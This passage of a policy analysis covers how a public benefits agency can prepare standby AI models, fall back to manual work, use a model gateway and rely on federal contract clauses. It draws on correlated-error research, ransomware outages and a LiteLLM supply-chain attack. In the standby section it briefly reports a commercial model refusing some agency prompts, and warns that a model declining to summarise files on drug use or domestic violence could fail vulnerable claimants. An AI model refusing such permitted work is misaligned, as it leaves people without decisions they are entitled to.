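Substitution corrects a fault only if the second model doesn't share it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using results from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and from 349 models on another set of 12,032.

Each question in the first set had four options, three of them wrong. When two models both answered wrongly, they would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. They agreed about 60% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

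Changing supplier made less difference than one might hope. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points in the first set. Accuracy had a stronger association with agreement, which rose by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, even after allowing for the company. The most accurate candidates for a standby may therefore be the ones most likely to repeat the current model's mistakes.

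The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. The answer key can be wrong too, and then two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. This would make accurate models in particular look too similar. The 60% and 42% figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often one model fails where another succeeds.

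But the study didn't rely only on exam questions. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were correlated there as well. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas unrelated rankings would have excluded only

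0.75²⁰ = 0.3%.

Some employers picked the same model, which accounts for part of the gap. Still, if a second model agrees with a refusal, a benefits agency shouldn't treat that as an independent review.

The same problem affects testing. In the study, a model used to mark other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. An agency that uses its current model to mark the standby's answers could easily approve a standby with the same faults. People should determine the correct answers to the test cases.

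Suppose the benefits agency tests two candidates on 1,000 old claims. The current model gets 50 of them wrong, and so does each candidate:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims it gets wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, claims the current model also gets wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Claims that only the candidate gets wrong | 20 | 45 |

Candidates A and B both score 95%, but switching to A would correct 20 of the current model's 50 errors, while switching to B would correct 45. If a candidate's errors were unrelated to the current model's, the two models would share only two or three.

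If the agency can keep only one standby, candidate B is usually the safer choice. Caseworkers already know 30 of A's 50 mistakes from the current model, while most of B's would be new to them, so A might be better if the agency only needed protection against a supplier's withdrawal. But an agency seldom knows in advance why it will have to switch. It can teach caseworkers about B's mistakes beforehand, whereas it can do little about a fault that A shares with the current model once an incident has begun.

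### Qualifying a standby model

The Pentagon's experience and these experiments suggest a procedure for preparing a standby:

1. Choose candidates from other suppliers and ask how they are related to the current model, since related models can inherit the same hidden fault.
2. Adapt the prompt to each candidate.
3. Run the current model and the candidate on the same claims.
4. Compare which claims each gets wrong, as well as how many.
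5. Get the chosen version approved for the task.
6. Give it a small share of live work.
7. Brief caseworkers on its mistakes.
8. Repeat the tests when either model or the prompt changes.

The benefits agency can draw test cases from the work of its reviewers, who recheck 100 finished decisions a day and so establish the right answer to 1,000 claims in ten working days. Staff should add rare and difficult claims, because a type that makes up 1% of the caseload would appear only about ten times in that sample. They also need claims that a model might refuse to discuss. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts, according to the California ruling. The benefits agency's files may describe drug use or domestic violence, and a standby model that won't summarise them could fail some of the most vulnerable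 claimants.

Using the same claims for both models makes a small difference easier to detect. Suppose the standby gets 35 claims wrong that the current model gets right, and gets 15 right that the current model gets wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these 50 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and 35 or more would go against the standby only about once in 300 tests. The agency can be fairly confident that the standby is worse, by

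(35 − 15) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points.

A worse standby can still be useful. At 4,000 claims a day, an extra 2 percentage points of errors means 80 more wrong decisions. At the earlier figure of $1,000 each, using the standby for D days costs $80,000 × D. Working without any model for D days costs $18,000 × D × (D + 1) in delays. Using the standby is cheaper when

D + 1 > 80,000 / 18,000 = 4.4,

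which means for any interruption of four days or more. With 5 extra percentage points of errors, the break-even point is 11 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. An agency without spare capacity should switch sooner than this, because its backlog keeps costing money after the first model returns. The calculation also assumes that the extra errors are ordinary ones. If the standby gives unlawful advice, the agency shouldn't approve it for that task at all.

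The agency should approve a standby model in advance, specifying the exact version, host and task. Security, privacy and legal staff can then complete their reviews before a switch is needed, and the official who orders it won't have to wait for their signatures. For high-impact AI, the testing and impact assessment that M-25-21 requires should also cover the standby. If the agency approves a model only "for general use", caseworkers may find during an emergency that nobody has checked whether it is allowed to read medical records.

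Running the standby on live claims reveals problems that tests on old claims can't, such as an expired password or a slow connection. The agency could send it 1% of claims, or 40 a day. With 200 caseworkers, each would see one of its drafts about every five working days, often enough to stay familiar with it. If the standby's error rate is 2 percentage points higher, it would add about 0.8 wrong decisions a day. The reviewers could catch most of these by checking all 40 before the letters go out.

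That leaves only 60 daily rechecks for the current model. A fault in that model would take eight or nine working days to confirm instead of five, so the agency may need another reviewer or two. The agency also needs to test the standby model briefly at full volume, because a model that handles 40 claims a day may not have enough capacity for 4,000.

The comparison of errors can be used to train staff. For candidate B, there were 45 claims that only the standby got wrong. A supervisor could sort these by type and go through a dozen with caseworkers. If the standby often overlooks a second employer, for instance, caseworkers would learn to check for one when reviewing its drafts. The screen should show which model wrote each draft so that caseworkers know which mistakes to look for. Reviewers should also check more decisions than usual in the first week after a full switch.

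When the current model develops a fault, staff should run the failed claims through the standby before switching, because the earlier tests may have contained no examples of that fault. This check takes minutes. Switching won't help if the standby makes the same errors. If it gets those claims right, the manager can order the switch with much better evidence than two average scores.

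## Fallback: running the service without a model

An agency needs a fallback when it has no other model it can trust, or while it waits for a replacement. Staff can hold the work in a queue, do it by hand, apply fixed rules or offer a reduced service.

| Fallback | Example at the benefits agency | Suitable tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Routine claims wait until a model is available | Work that keeps and has no early deadline | Someone has to clear the queue later |
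| Work by hand | Caseworkers read the files and write the decisions themselves | Urgent or disputed cases that need judgement | It is slow, and staff have to know how |
| Fixed rules | Every expiring benefit continues at its current rate for three months | Large groups of similar cases where mistakes are cheap to correct | The rule ignores individual circumstances |
| Reduced service | The agency accepts only urgent claims, or replaces its chatbot with a search page | Services that people can do without or get elsewhere | Some people won't get help they need |

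An agency can combine these options. If 1,000 of the invented agency's 4,000 daily claims are renewals, extending them automatically slows the backlog's growth from 2,400 claims a day to 1,400. A rule like this should favour the claimant, because extending a benefit by mistake costs the agency some money, while refusing one by mistake could leave someone unable to pay their rent. Robodebt's simple formula did great harm because it decided against people.

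### How long a service can go without its model

Planners already have measures for this, which they developed for ordinary computer failures. Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, define three:

- The maximum tolerable downtime is the total time for which the people responsible for a service will accept its disruption.
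- The recovery time objective is the longest that a system the service depends on can be unavailable before the effects become unacceptable.
- The recovery point objective is the moment before the failure to which the agency needs to be able to restore its data.

For an AI deployment, the maximum tolerable downtime applies to the service, such as deciding claims, and the recovery time objective applies to the model or its replacement. NIST explains that the recovery time objective normally has to be shorter, because staff need time to catch up once the system is back. At the benefits agency, catching up takes much longer than the outage itself. Ten working days without a model leave 24,000 claims waiting, as in the earlier example. Suppose staff then work 10% overtime and clear 4,400 claims a day, 400 more than arrive. Clearing the backlog takes

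24,000 / 400 = 60 working days.

Each day without the model therefore creates a backlog that takes six more days to clear. If managers will tolerate 35 working days of disruption in total, they need a working model within five days, because clearing the backlog will take the other 30.

Most of the delay comes after the model returns. At the earlier cost of $15 per waiting claim per day, the ten-day outage costs $1.98 million, and the 60 days of catching up cost

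$15 × 400 × (59 + 58 + … + 1) = $10.6 million.

The earlier stopping rule included only the cost during the outage. The agency can reduce the cost after the outage by working its overtime over a shorter period. At 20% overtime, staff would clear the backlog in 30 days and the delay would cost $5.2 million. Total overtime would not change, because staff would process the same 24,000 extra claims.

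After an ordinary failure, staff restore the latest backup. But if a misbehaving model has been writing errors into case files for weeks, that backup contains them too. Staff then need to know when the fault began so they can choose an earlier recovery point.

Different tasks also need different limits. US agencies must be able to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and keep them going for up to 30 days, according to NIST. A chatbot that only repeats what is on a website could stay off for months. Among benefit claims, suppose 30% are urgent because the claimant has no other income:

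4,000 × 0.30 = 1,200 urgent claims a day.

The agency's 200 caseworkers can clear 1,600 claims a day by hand, which covers the 1,200 urgent claims and 400 others. If a better model had allowed the agency to cut half its caseworkers, the remaining 100 could clear only 800 a day, leaving 400 urgent claims unprocessed each day. After ten days, 4,000 people with no other income would be waiting. An agency should do this calculation before it cuts staff.

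The fallback also needs a way to identify urgent claims if the model normally sorts them. A question on the claim form about other income would be enough for a first sort.

### Ireland's health service in 2021

Ransomware attacks on two health services have shown how much work staff can do without their usual systems. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment, and both services lost most of their computers to it. These attacks are closer to the worst case an agency should plan for. Losing an AI model would usually be much less disruptive, because caseworkers would still have their files, email and phones.

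On 14 May 2021 the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, discovered a cyber attack and switched off all its IT systems. Staff immediately lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, according to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but recovery took months. By 21 September the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) likewise puts the time to restore service at 130 days.

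Daily outpatient appointments fell by 70% to 80% in the first week, according to The Irish News' *Hack of Republic's health IT system has had catastrophic impact* (2021). The Irish Times' *Cyberattack* reported that the HSE was cancelling about 7,000 patients' appointments a day. There is no reliable total for missed appointments. *Delayed cancer diagnoses fears over HSE cyberattack backlog*, a press report reposted by Dissent (2021), said about 10,000 patients had missed appointments, which would be less than two days' cancellations at that rate. In the same report, a leader of the Irish Hospital Consultants Association said laboratories and radiology managed only about 5% of normal activity for three to four weeks.

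Paper worked best where staff had never stopped using it. PwC concluded that services with paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023), based on focus groups with 36 health workers, reports that the effect on some paper-based community services was "negligible". In computerised departments, many staff had never recorded anything on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to train them during the emergency.

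Paper also couldn't replace information that existed only on the computers. Radiotherapy staff couldn't tell patients to stay at home because they had no way to find out who the patients were. Clinicians reconstructed some very high radiotherapy doses from memory. Backup systems held only 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon became useless. The researchers recruited people from the services that the attack had affected most, so their study doesn't show how common these problems were.

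The HSE had never planned for losing all its IT and had no list of which clinical systems to restore first. PwC advises other organisations to prepare workarounds that can last several weeks. During the manual period, staff had given some patients temporary record numbers, and in December they were still matching these to the patients' existing files.

A benefits agency can look for similar gaps in advance. If the model's summary is the only convenient way to read a 300-page claim file, for example, caseworkers will be much slower without it. A short summary written by a person, or at least an index of the documents in each file, would help.

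### London's blood tests in 2024

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. After a ransomware attack on 3 June 2024, its staff had to do many steps on paper. This significantly reduced the number of tests they could do, according to SYNLAB's *Cyber attack update* (2024), which comes from one of the company's owners. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) traces the recovery:

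| Week in 2024 | Laboratory capacity | Planned procedures postponed | Hospital appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
| 17–23 June | 45% | 205 | 1,300 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 22–28 July | 67% | 52 | 1,074 |
| 5–11 August | 85% | 13 | 53 |
| 12–18 August | 100% | 3 | 29 |

With about half their normal laboratory capacity, hospitals were postponing 83% fewer procedures than in the first week. Postponed appointments rose over the same period, which suggests hospitals used the tests they had for the patients who needed them most. But capacity stayed at 54% for three weeks during the recovery, so an agency shouldn't assume its own manual output will keep improving.

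Family doctors fared worse. The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack* reports that Synnovis could process at most 400 of the roughly 10,000 samples they normally send each day, or 4%. The company asked for "critical" tests only and let doctors decide which qualified, but it still received many more than it could process. BBC News' *Blood test delays continue after cyber attack* reports that it also couldn't track the unprocessed samples. A reduced service works only if the people submitting requests follow its limits. Blood samples, unlike benefit claims, also spoil if they are left in a queue.

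The hospitals couldn't match donated blood to each patient, so they followed a fixed rule of giving type O, which is safe for everyone. The rule protected patients but contributed to a national shortage of type O blood, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Similarly, an agency that extends every benefit automatically shifts some of the burden to its budget.

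In total, the two most affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), Synnovis had fully restored its services by December, six months after the attack. Claims Journal (2025) published a Bloomberg count of two cases of major harm to patients, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of minor harm. The Independent reported that a later count had reached about 170 patients by June 2025, one of them severely harmed.

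### Whether staff forget how to work without AI

The calculations so far assume that a caseworker can still clear 8 claims a day by hand. That may be too optimistic if the caseworker has used a model for years.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

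The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and something else could have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most, hardly changed, although there were too few to reveal a small decline. In a published reply to critics, three of the researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

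A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
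| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is removed. That would only partly reassure an agency, because a fallback has to work from the first day. The Norwegian trial collected its final examinations over months, so it could have missed a brief decline at the start.

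There is still little evidence, even in medicine. Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on doctors and AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found that only the Polish study had directly measured doctors' unaided skill after exposure to AI, although the Norwegian trial had already appeared. Neither study's percentages apply to office work, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a quick visual task, whereas a caseworker reads documents and applies written rules.

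A more predictable problem is that new staff may never learn to work by hand. The Irish focus groups described this problem with paper records. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a similar finding from a trauma centre, where trainee surgeons who were good with digital systems struggled with manual ones after an attack, and senior surgeons had to teach them.

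Suppose 15% of the benefits agency's caseworkers leave each year and new ones replace them. After five years,

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

of the staff, or about 111 people, will have joined since the model arrived. If they clear only 4 claims a day by hand, while the other 89 still clear 8, the agency's manual capacity is

111 × 4 + 89 × 8 = 1,156 claims a day.

Without the model, the agency could no longer cover its 1,200 urgent claims, even though it has as many caseworkers as before and they all still know how to do the work.

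### The cost of keeping manual capacity

Paying a full reserve of caseworkers to be ready for a rare outage would waste public money, and a standby model is much cheaper. The agency would need 500 caseworkers to handle all 4,000 claims by hand, 300 more than it employs. At $80,000 each, the extra caseworkers would cost $24 million a year. A ten-day outage costs $12.6 million in delays, including the time to clear the backlog, so the reserve would pay for itself only if the agency lost its model for ten days about twice a year.

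The agency needs only enough reserve staff to handle urgent claims, and it can keep them ready in several ways.

One option is to rotate staff through manual work. If each of the 200 caseworkers spends one day in 20 without the model, about 10 work by hand on any given day. Each of those 10 clears 12 fewer claims than usual, so the agency needs six more caseworkers to make up the 120 claims lost each day. The six cost $480,000 a year, or 2% of the cost of the full reserve. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend similar "AI-off practice" for doctors, and separate measurements of their performance with and without AI. At the benefits agency, rotation would also produce 80 decisions a day that the model hadn't influenced, which reviewers could compare with the model-assisted ones.

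Rotation isn't enough for an agency that has cut too many staff. The agency with 100 caseworkers can't process 400 of its urgent claims each day, which 50 more trained people could clear. It could recruit former caseworkers who now work in other departments. If each practised for two days a year, the total would be 100 working days, less than half of one full-time job. The agency would also have to keep their logins and training up to date, and their current managers would have to agree to release them.

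Agencies can also help each other. After the Synnovis attack, hospitals elsewhere took on some operations and other laboratories tested blood from family doctors' patients, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). *Clinical and IT staff called in to increase Synnovis capability after hack* (McDonald, 2024) reported that SYNLAB brought in clinical and IT staff from its wider network. In Ireland, private hospitals treated some cancer patients.

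This worked in London because the other laboratories hadn't lost their systems. Two benefits agencies that use the same hosted model could lose it on the same evening, as Fable 5's customers did in June 2026, and neither would have staff to spare. An agency should therefore choose a partner that uses a different supplier, and settle beforehand whether the partner's staff may legally read its claimants' files.

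For most agencies, a reasonable aim is to handle urgent cases by hand and let routine ones wait for a standby model. Cutting staff below what the urgent cases require saves money every year, but it leaves people without income if both models fail or a withdrawal order covers both.

### A drill that measures the switch

An agency can find out whether its fallback works by turning the model off on an ordinary day. OMB memorandum M-25-21 calls for a fail-safe but not a drill. NIST's guide for federal computer systems, however, lists contingency plan testing as a requirement at every impact level, and its sample policy calls for a test every year. But an agency might meet this requirement by restoring a database from backup, without any caseworker deciding a claim by hand, so the test should include the people who do the work.

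The benefits agency could start with one team of 20 caseworkers for one day:

1. A supervisor reports an invented fault, and an observer notes the time.
2. The official with the authority to stop the model gives the order for that team.
3. Technicians switch the model off and confirm from the logs that it has stopped answering the team's requests.
4. Caseworkers sort the day's claims by urgency and work through them by hand.
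5. Reviewers recheck the decisions and look for urgent claims that the team put in the wrong pile.
6. Technicians restore the model, and the observer records how long the team takes to clear its backlog.

The times between these steps show how long the decision, the disabling and the restoration take. The drill doesn't measure detection, because the supervisor announces the fault. To test detection, the agency could add some old claims with known errors to the reviewers' daily sample and see how soon they notice the errors.

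The most important result is the number of claims the team clears. If the 20 caseworkers finish 110 instead of the expected 160, each is clearing 5.5 a day. The whole agency could then manage only

200 × 5.5 = 1,100 claims a day,

or 100 fewer than its urgent claims. The agency would have time to train more people before a real outage.

Drills delay real claims, so the agency should keep each drill small. A team that clears 160 claims instead of 400 during a drill leaves 240 waiting. With 10% overtime, the team catches up in six days. At $15 per claim per day, the delay costs $12,600. The agency can further reduce the harm by passing any unfinished urgent claims to another team on the evening of the drill.

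A one-day drill can't show how staff cope with a long outage. Some of the Irish health workers worked 16-hour days, and their backup data soon went out of date. To test for such problems, one team could work without the model for two weeks every few years. By the second week, managers would see whether staff were getting faster with practice or slower from fatigue, and whether the lists and forms printed on the first day were still useful.

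## Architecture and contract terms that keep a model replaceable

An agency with a tested standby model can still take weeks to switch to it if programmers have written the current model's name, format and access key into dozens of applications. The agency can avoid this by building its software so that applications don't depend on a particular model. It also needs contracts that give it enough notice and the right to take its data elsewhere.

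### How a gateway handles a request

When a caseworker at the invented benefits agency asks for a draft decision, a gateway handles the request like this:

1. The application sends the claim to the gateway with the name of the task, "draft decision". It doesn't name a model.
2. The gateway checks that this application is allowed to use that task.
3. It looks up the task in a routing table, which lists the approved model version, prompt and settings.
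4. It converts the request to the supplier's format, adds the agency's access key and sends it to the model.
5. It converts the answer to the agency's own format and saves a record of the exchange.
6. The application shows the draft to the caseworker.

An administrator replaces the model by editing one line of the routing table. New requests then go to the standby model, with the prompt staff have adapted for it. The administrator can also send 1% of claims to the standby, or withdraw the current model from a single type of claim.

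Many gateways can switch models automatically when one stops responding. The agency should allow switching only to models it has approved for the same task. Automatic switching does not help when a model responds promptly but gives wrong answers.

### Forty applications with and without a gateway

Suppose an agency has forty applications that use the same model. It can cut them all off quickly with or without a gateway, but it can restore them sooner with one. Say an engineer needs two days to change and release each application that calls the supplier directly, and testing a new model takes three days per application.

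| Work | Forty direct connections | Forty applications behind a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Find what uses the model | Search forty programs and ask the integrators | Read the routing table |
| Change the connections | 40 × 2 = 80 days | About 1 day |
| Test the new model | 40 × 3 = 120 days | 120 days |
| Review the new supplier's security | Once | Once |
| Approve high-impact uses | One by one | One by one |

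The gateway cuts the work by about 40%, from 200 days to 121. It doesn't shorten testing, because a model that drafts decisions well may still summarise medical reports badly.

But the agency can do the testing and approval before an emergency, and the gateway then makes a much bigger difference. Four engineers would still need 20 working days to change forty direct connections, compared with one day for the routing table. They could also write the second set of connections in advance, but would then have to maintain forty pieces of software that nobody normally uses.

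An agency with only two or three applications may not need a gateway. It could put the model's name and address in each application's settings file and change them by hand.

### What a gateway can't carry over

A gateway can translate requests, but it can't supply features the new model lacks. If an application uses a supplier's built-in web search, for example, the agency has to find an equivalent or provide its own. Fine-tuning doesn't transfer either. If the agency kept the training examples, it can train the replacement on them, but it then has to test the result as a new model. The agency can often export stored memory as text, but staff should check any notes a misbehaving model wrote before giving them to another model.

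Agents are the hardest systems to switch to another model, because a workflow designed for one model relies on how that model calls tools, when it asks for help and when it decides a task is finished. A replacement might repeat a step or stop too early. The agency should keep the list of completed steps in its own database, where another agent or a caseworker can read it, and test the replacement on a copy of the payment system.

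Suppose 28 of the 40 applications only send and receive text, eight use a supplier's tools or fine-tuning, and four are agents. The gateway could switch the 28 on the first day, while the other 12 would need more work. Any of those 12 that handle urgent cases need a fallback that doesn't depend on switching models quickly.

### Failures and break-ins at the gateway

If the gateway fails, all forty applications lose their models at once. It can still make each application more reliable. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and the gateway 0.1% of the time. An application that can reach two suppliers through the gateway is without a model for about

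0.1% + (0.5% × 0.5%) = 0.1025%

of the time, or nine hours a year. This assumes that the suppliers fail independently, which they may not if they share a host. The agency can run a second copy of the gateway in another data centre, and keep a direct connection for the few applications that handle urgent work.

A break-in is more dangerous than an outage, because a gateway holds the keys to every supplier and handles every request. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to many models. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 97 million a month. The attackers had obtained a token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, according to *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

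The malicious code searched computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, it sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing one of the two versions was enough to trigger the theft. The site that distributed the program quarantined it within hours. Comparitech reports an estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials, but that figure doesn't show how many gave access to a model or belonged to a government.

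A theft like this could cost an agency its main model and its standby on the same day, because staff would have to cancel the keys to both. A few precautions would limit the damage:

- Pin the version of the gateway software, and wait several days before installing a new release unless it fixes an urgent flaw. This would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM versions.
- Keep the keys for the emergency direct connection somewhere the gateway can't read them.
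- Give each application its own key, with a spending limit, so that staff can cancel one without stopping the others.

### What the agency should hold itself

An agency that stores its prompts, tests and records only in a supplier's account may lose them when it leaves that supplier. It should keep its own copies of them, along with its fine-tuning examples, its search indexes, and the documents and software it needs to rebuild those indexes. Accounts with model suppliers should be in the agency's name. If an integrator owns the accounts, ending the integrator's contract could cut off both the main model and the standby.

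Test cases belong on this list too. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that OpenAI scheduled its tool for running tests to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model. If the agency keeps its test cases and correct answers in ordinary files, it can run them with any tool.

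The gateway is a convenient place to log decisions because every request passes through it. But its log can include only the request and the model's answer, not whether the caseworker accepted the draft or what the agency finally decided. The application should therefore attach the same reference number to the request, the caseworker's action and the final decision, so that staff can match them later.

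Storing these logs is cheap. At 32,000 tokens per claim and about four bytes per token, a year's records take up

4,000 × 32,000 × 4 × 250 bytes = 128 gigabytes.

Protecting the records is harder, since they contain claimants' medical and financial details. The gateway should be able to add records to the store but not read or delete old ones, so that someone who breaks into the gateway can't steal or erase them.

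The agency also needs an inventory that shows, for each application, the task, the exact model version, the host, the integrator, the standby and the official who can order a stop. Without one, it may have to ask around during a withdrawal, as the health department did with Claude. Contract disclosures are a good start, but staff should check them against invoices and network records of connections to model suppliers, because software vendors sometimes add AI features to products an agency already uses.

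Models used by subcontractors are the easiest for an agency to miss. The first public draft of the General Services Administration's AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, every AI system they used on a contract. The June revision allowed 120 days after work began if the contract set no deadline. A contractor could therefore use a model for almost four months before the agency learned of it, so the agency should set an earlier deadline in the contract.

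### USAi and GenAI.mil

The US government runs two large platforms that offer models from several suppliers. USAi, which GSA opened in August 2025, lets civilian agencies try and compare models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had added Grok and ChatGPT by the end of August 2026.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the department was wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. According to Vincent, his main reason was that the military's only model might have fallen behind its rivals in performance. This is a good reason to keep models replaceable even if none ever misbehaves.

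Neither platform offers much evidence about fast withdrawal. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi, so it can drop a supplier, but there is no public data on how long the removal took or what happened to users' unfinished work. People on a chat platform can choose another model and continue, but this doesn't switch the applications that agencies have built elsewhere.

GenAI.mil may not be able to act as a gateway for such applications. An official told Vincent in September that it had no API, the interface one program uses to call another, and that they couldn't build agents on it. But GenAI.mil staff had been training sailors to build agents in July, so access may vary between users.

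### M-25-22 and the GSA clause

In its 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, OMB asks agencies to guard against lock-in, a dependence on one supplier that makes leaving slow or expensive. It recommends contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, licensing, and transparent pricing. It leaves details such as how long an old and a new model should run side by side to individual contracts.

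GSA's clause fills in some of these details. The agency released a draft on 6 March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version at the end of September. Several terms changed along the way:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a new model before the old one ends | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | 30 days' notice and a minimum evaluation period | Reasonable efforts to give 30 or 15 days, with a weaker duty if another company retires the model |
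| Notice of a change that makes the model worse | Within 7 days of identifying it | Same | Same |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap for the contracting officer to fill in | 25% of the affected order |
| Companies with duties | Contractor answers for all its AI providers | Four roles, each with its own duties | Contractor, and subcontractors that handle government data |

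GSA's June draft defined four roles: the model's developer, its host, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished application (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA dropped those definitions from the final text, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 notice from the law firm Wiley.

The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change GSA can make to its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to, so many current deployments probably lack its protection.

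The right to suspend use at any time is the most valuable term for an agency whose model is misbehaving. Under the drafts, a supplier could have argued that the suspension should end because it had fixed the problem. The final wording lets the government decide whether to end the suspension.

The 30-day overlap helps with planned retirements, but it is too short for an agency that has done no preparation. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and the benefits agency needs 10 working days for tests and 20 for approval, so it would run out of time unless it did some of the work in parallel. The term also applies to a successor offered under the same contract, so it doesn't give the agency a second supplier.

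The duty is weaker still for a contractor that resells another company's model. Zava reports that the contractor must pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor model as soon as it is available.

The seven-day notice has a similar limit because the period starts when the contractor identifies the change. If an update adds 120 wrong decisions a day and the contractor notices immediately, it can still wait five working days before telling the agency:

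120 × 5 = 600 wrong decisions.

The agency's own daily rechecks could find the fault just as soon. The final clause does help, because it lets the government run its own automated tests on the system employees actually use. The contractor only has to make best efforts to provide the testing tools, so the agency should try them during a pilot.

Compensation won't cover the cost of a slow exit. If the benefits agency's order were worth $160,000 a year, the earlier estimate for a hosted model, compensation would be capped at $40,000. An 11-day interruption costs $2.4 million in delays, and decommissioning costs may not include delays.

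One term requires the contractor to permanently delete the government's data when the contract ends, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that hurries to end a contract after the supplier's model has wrongly refused benefits could therefore cause the loss of evidence that claimants need. Before sending the termination notice, the contracting officer should order the contractor in writing to preserve that material.

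The clause also excludes AI that contractors use only internally. This is reasonable for protecting government data, but it leaves those uses out of the inventory. An agency that might have to ban a supplier outright, as the Pentagon did, should ask contractors about them separately.

The European Union's model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, are voluntary. They follow the AI Act closely and cover matters such as documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, but leave payment, liability and delivery times to the main contract. A European agency that wants to run the old and new models side by side for a time would probably have to negotiate that in the main contract.

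### Suppliers' objections

Contractors' main complaint is that the clause makes them responsible for models they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argues in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that large model companies sell on standard terms and won't accept extra duties from each customer's contractor. An integrator can't give 30 days' notice of a model change if it only learns about the change afterwards.

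This objection is largely right, and GSA accepted part of it when it weakened the duty for models that another company retires. But the agency still loses the model on the same date, whichever company retires it. The Coalition suggests that GSA itself negotiate terms with the model companies and publish a list of those that accept. That seems better than having hundreds of integrators negotiate separately, since GSA already makes government-wide deals with several of these companies.

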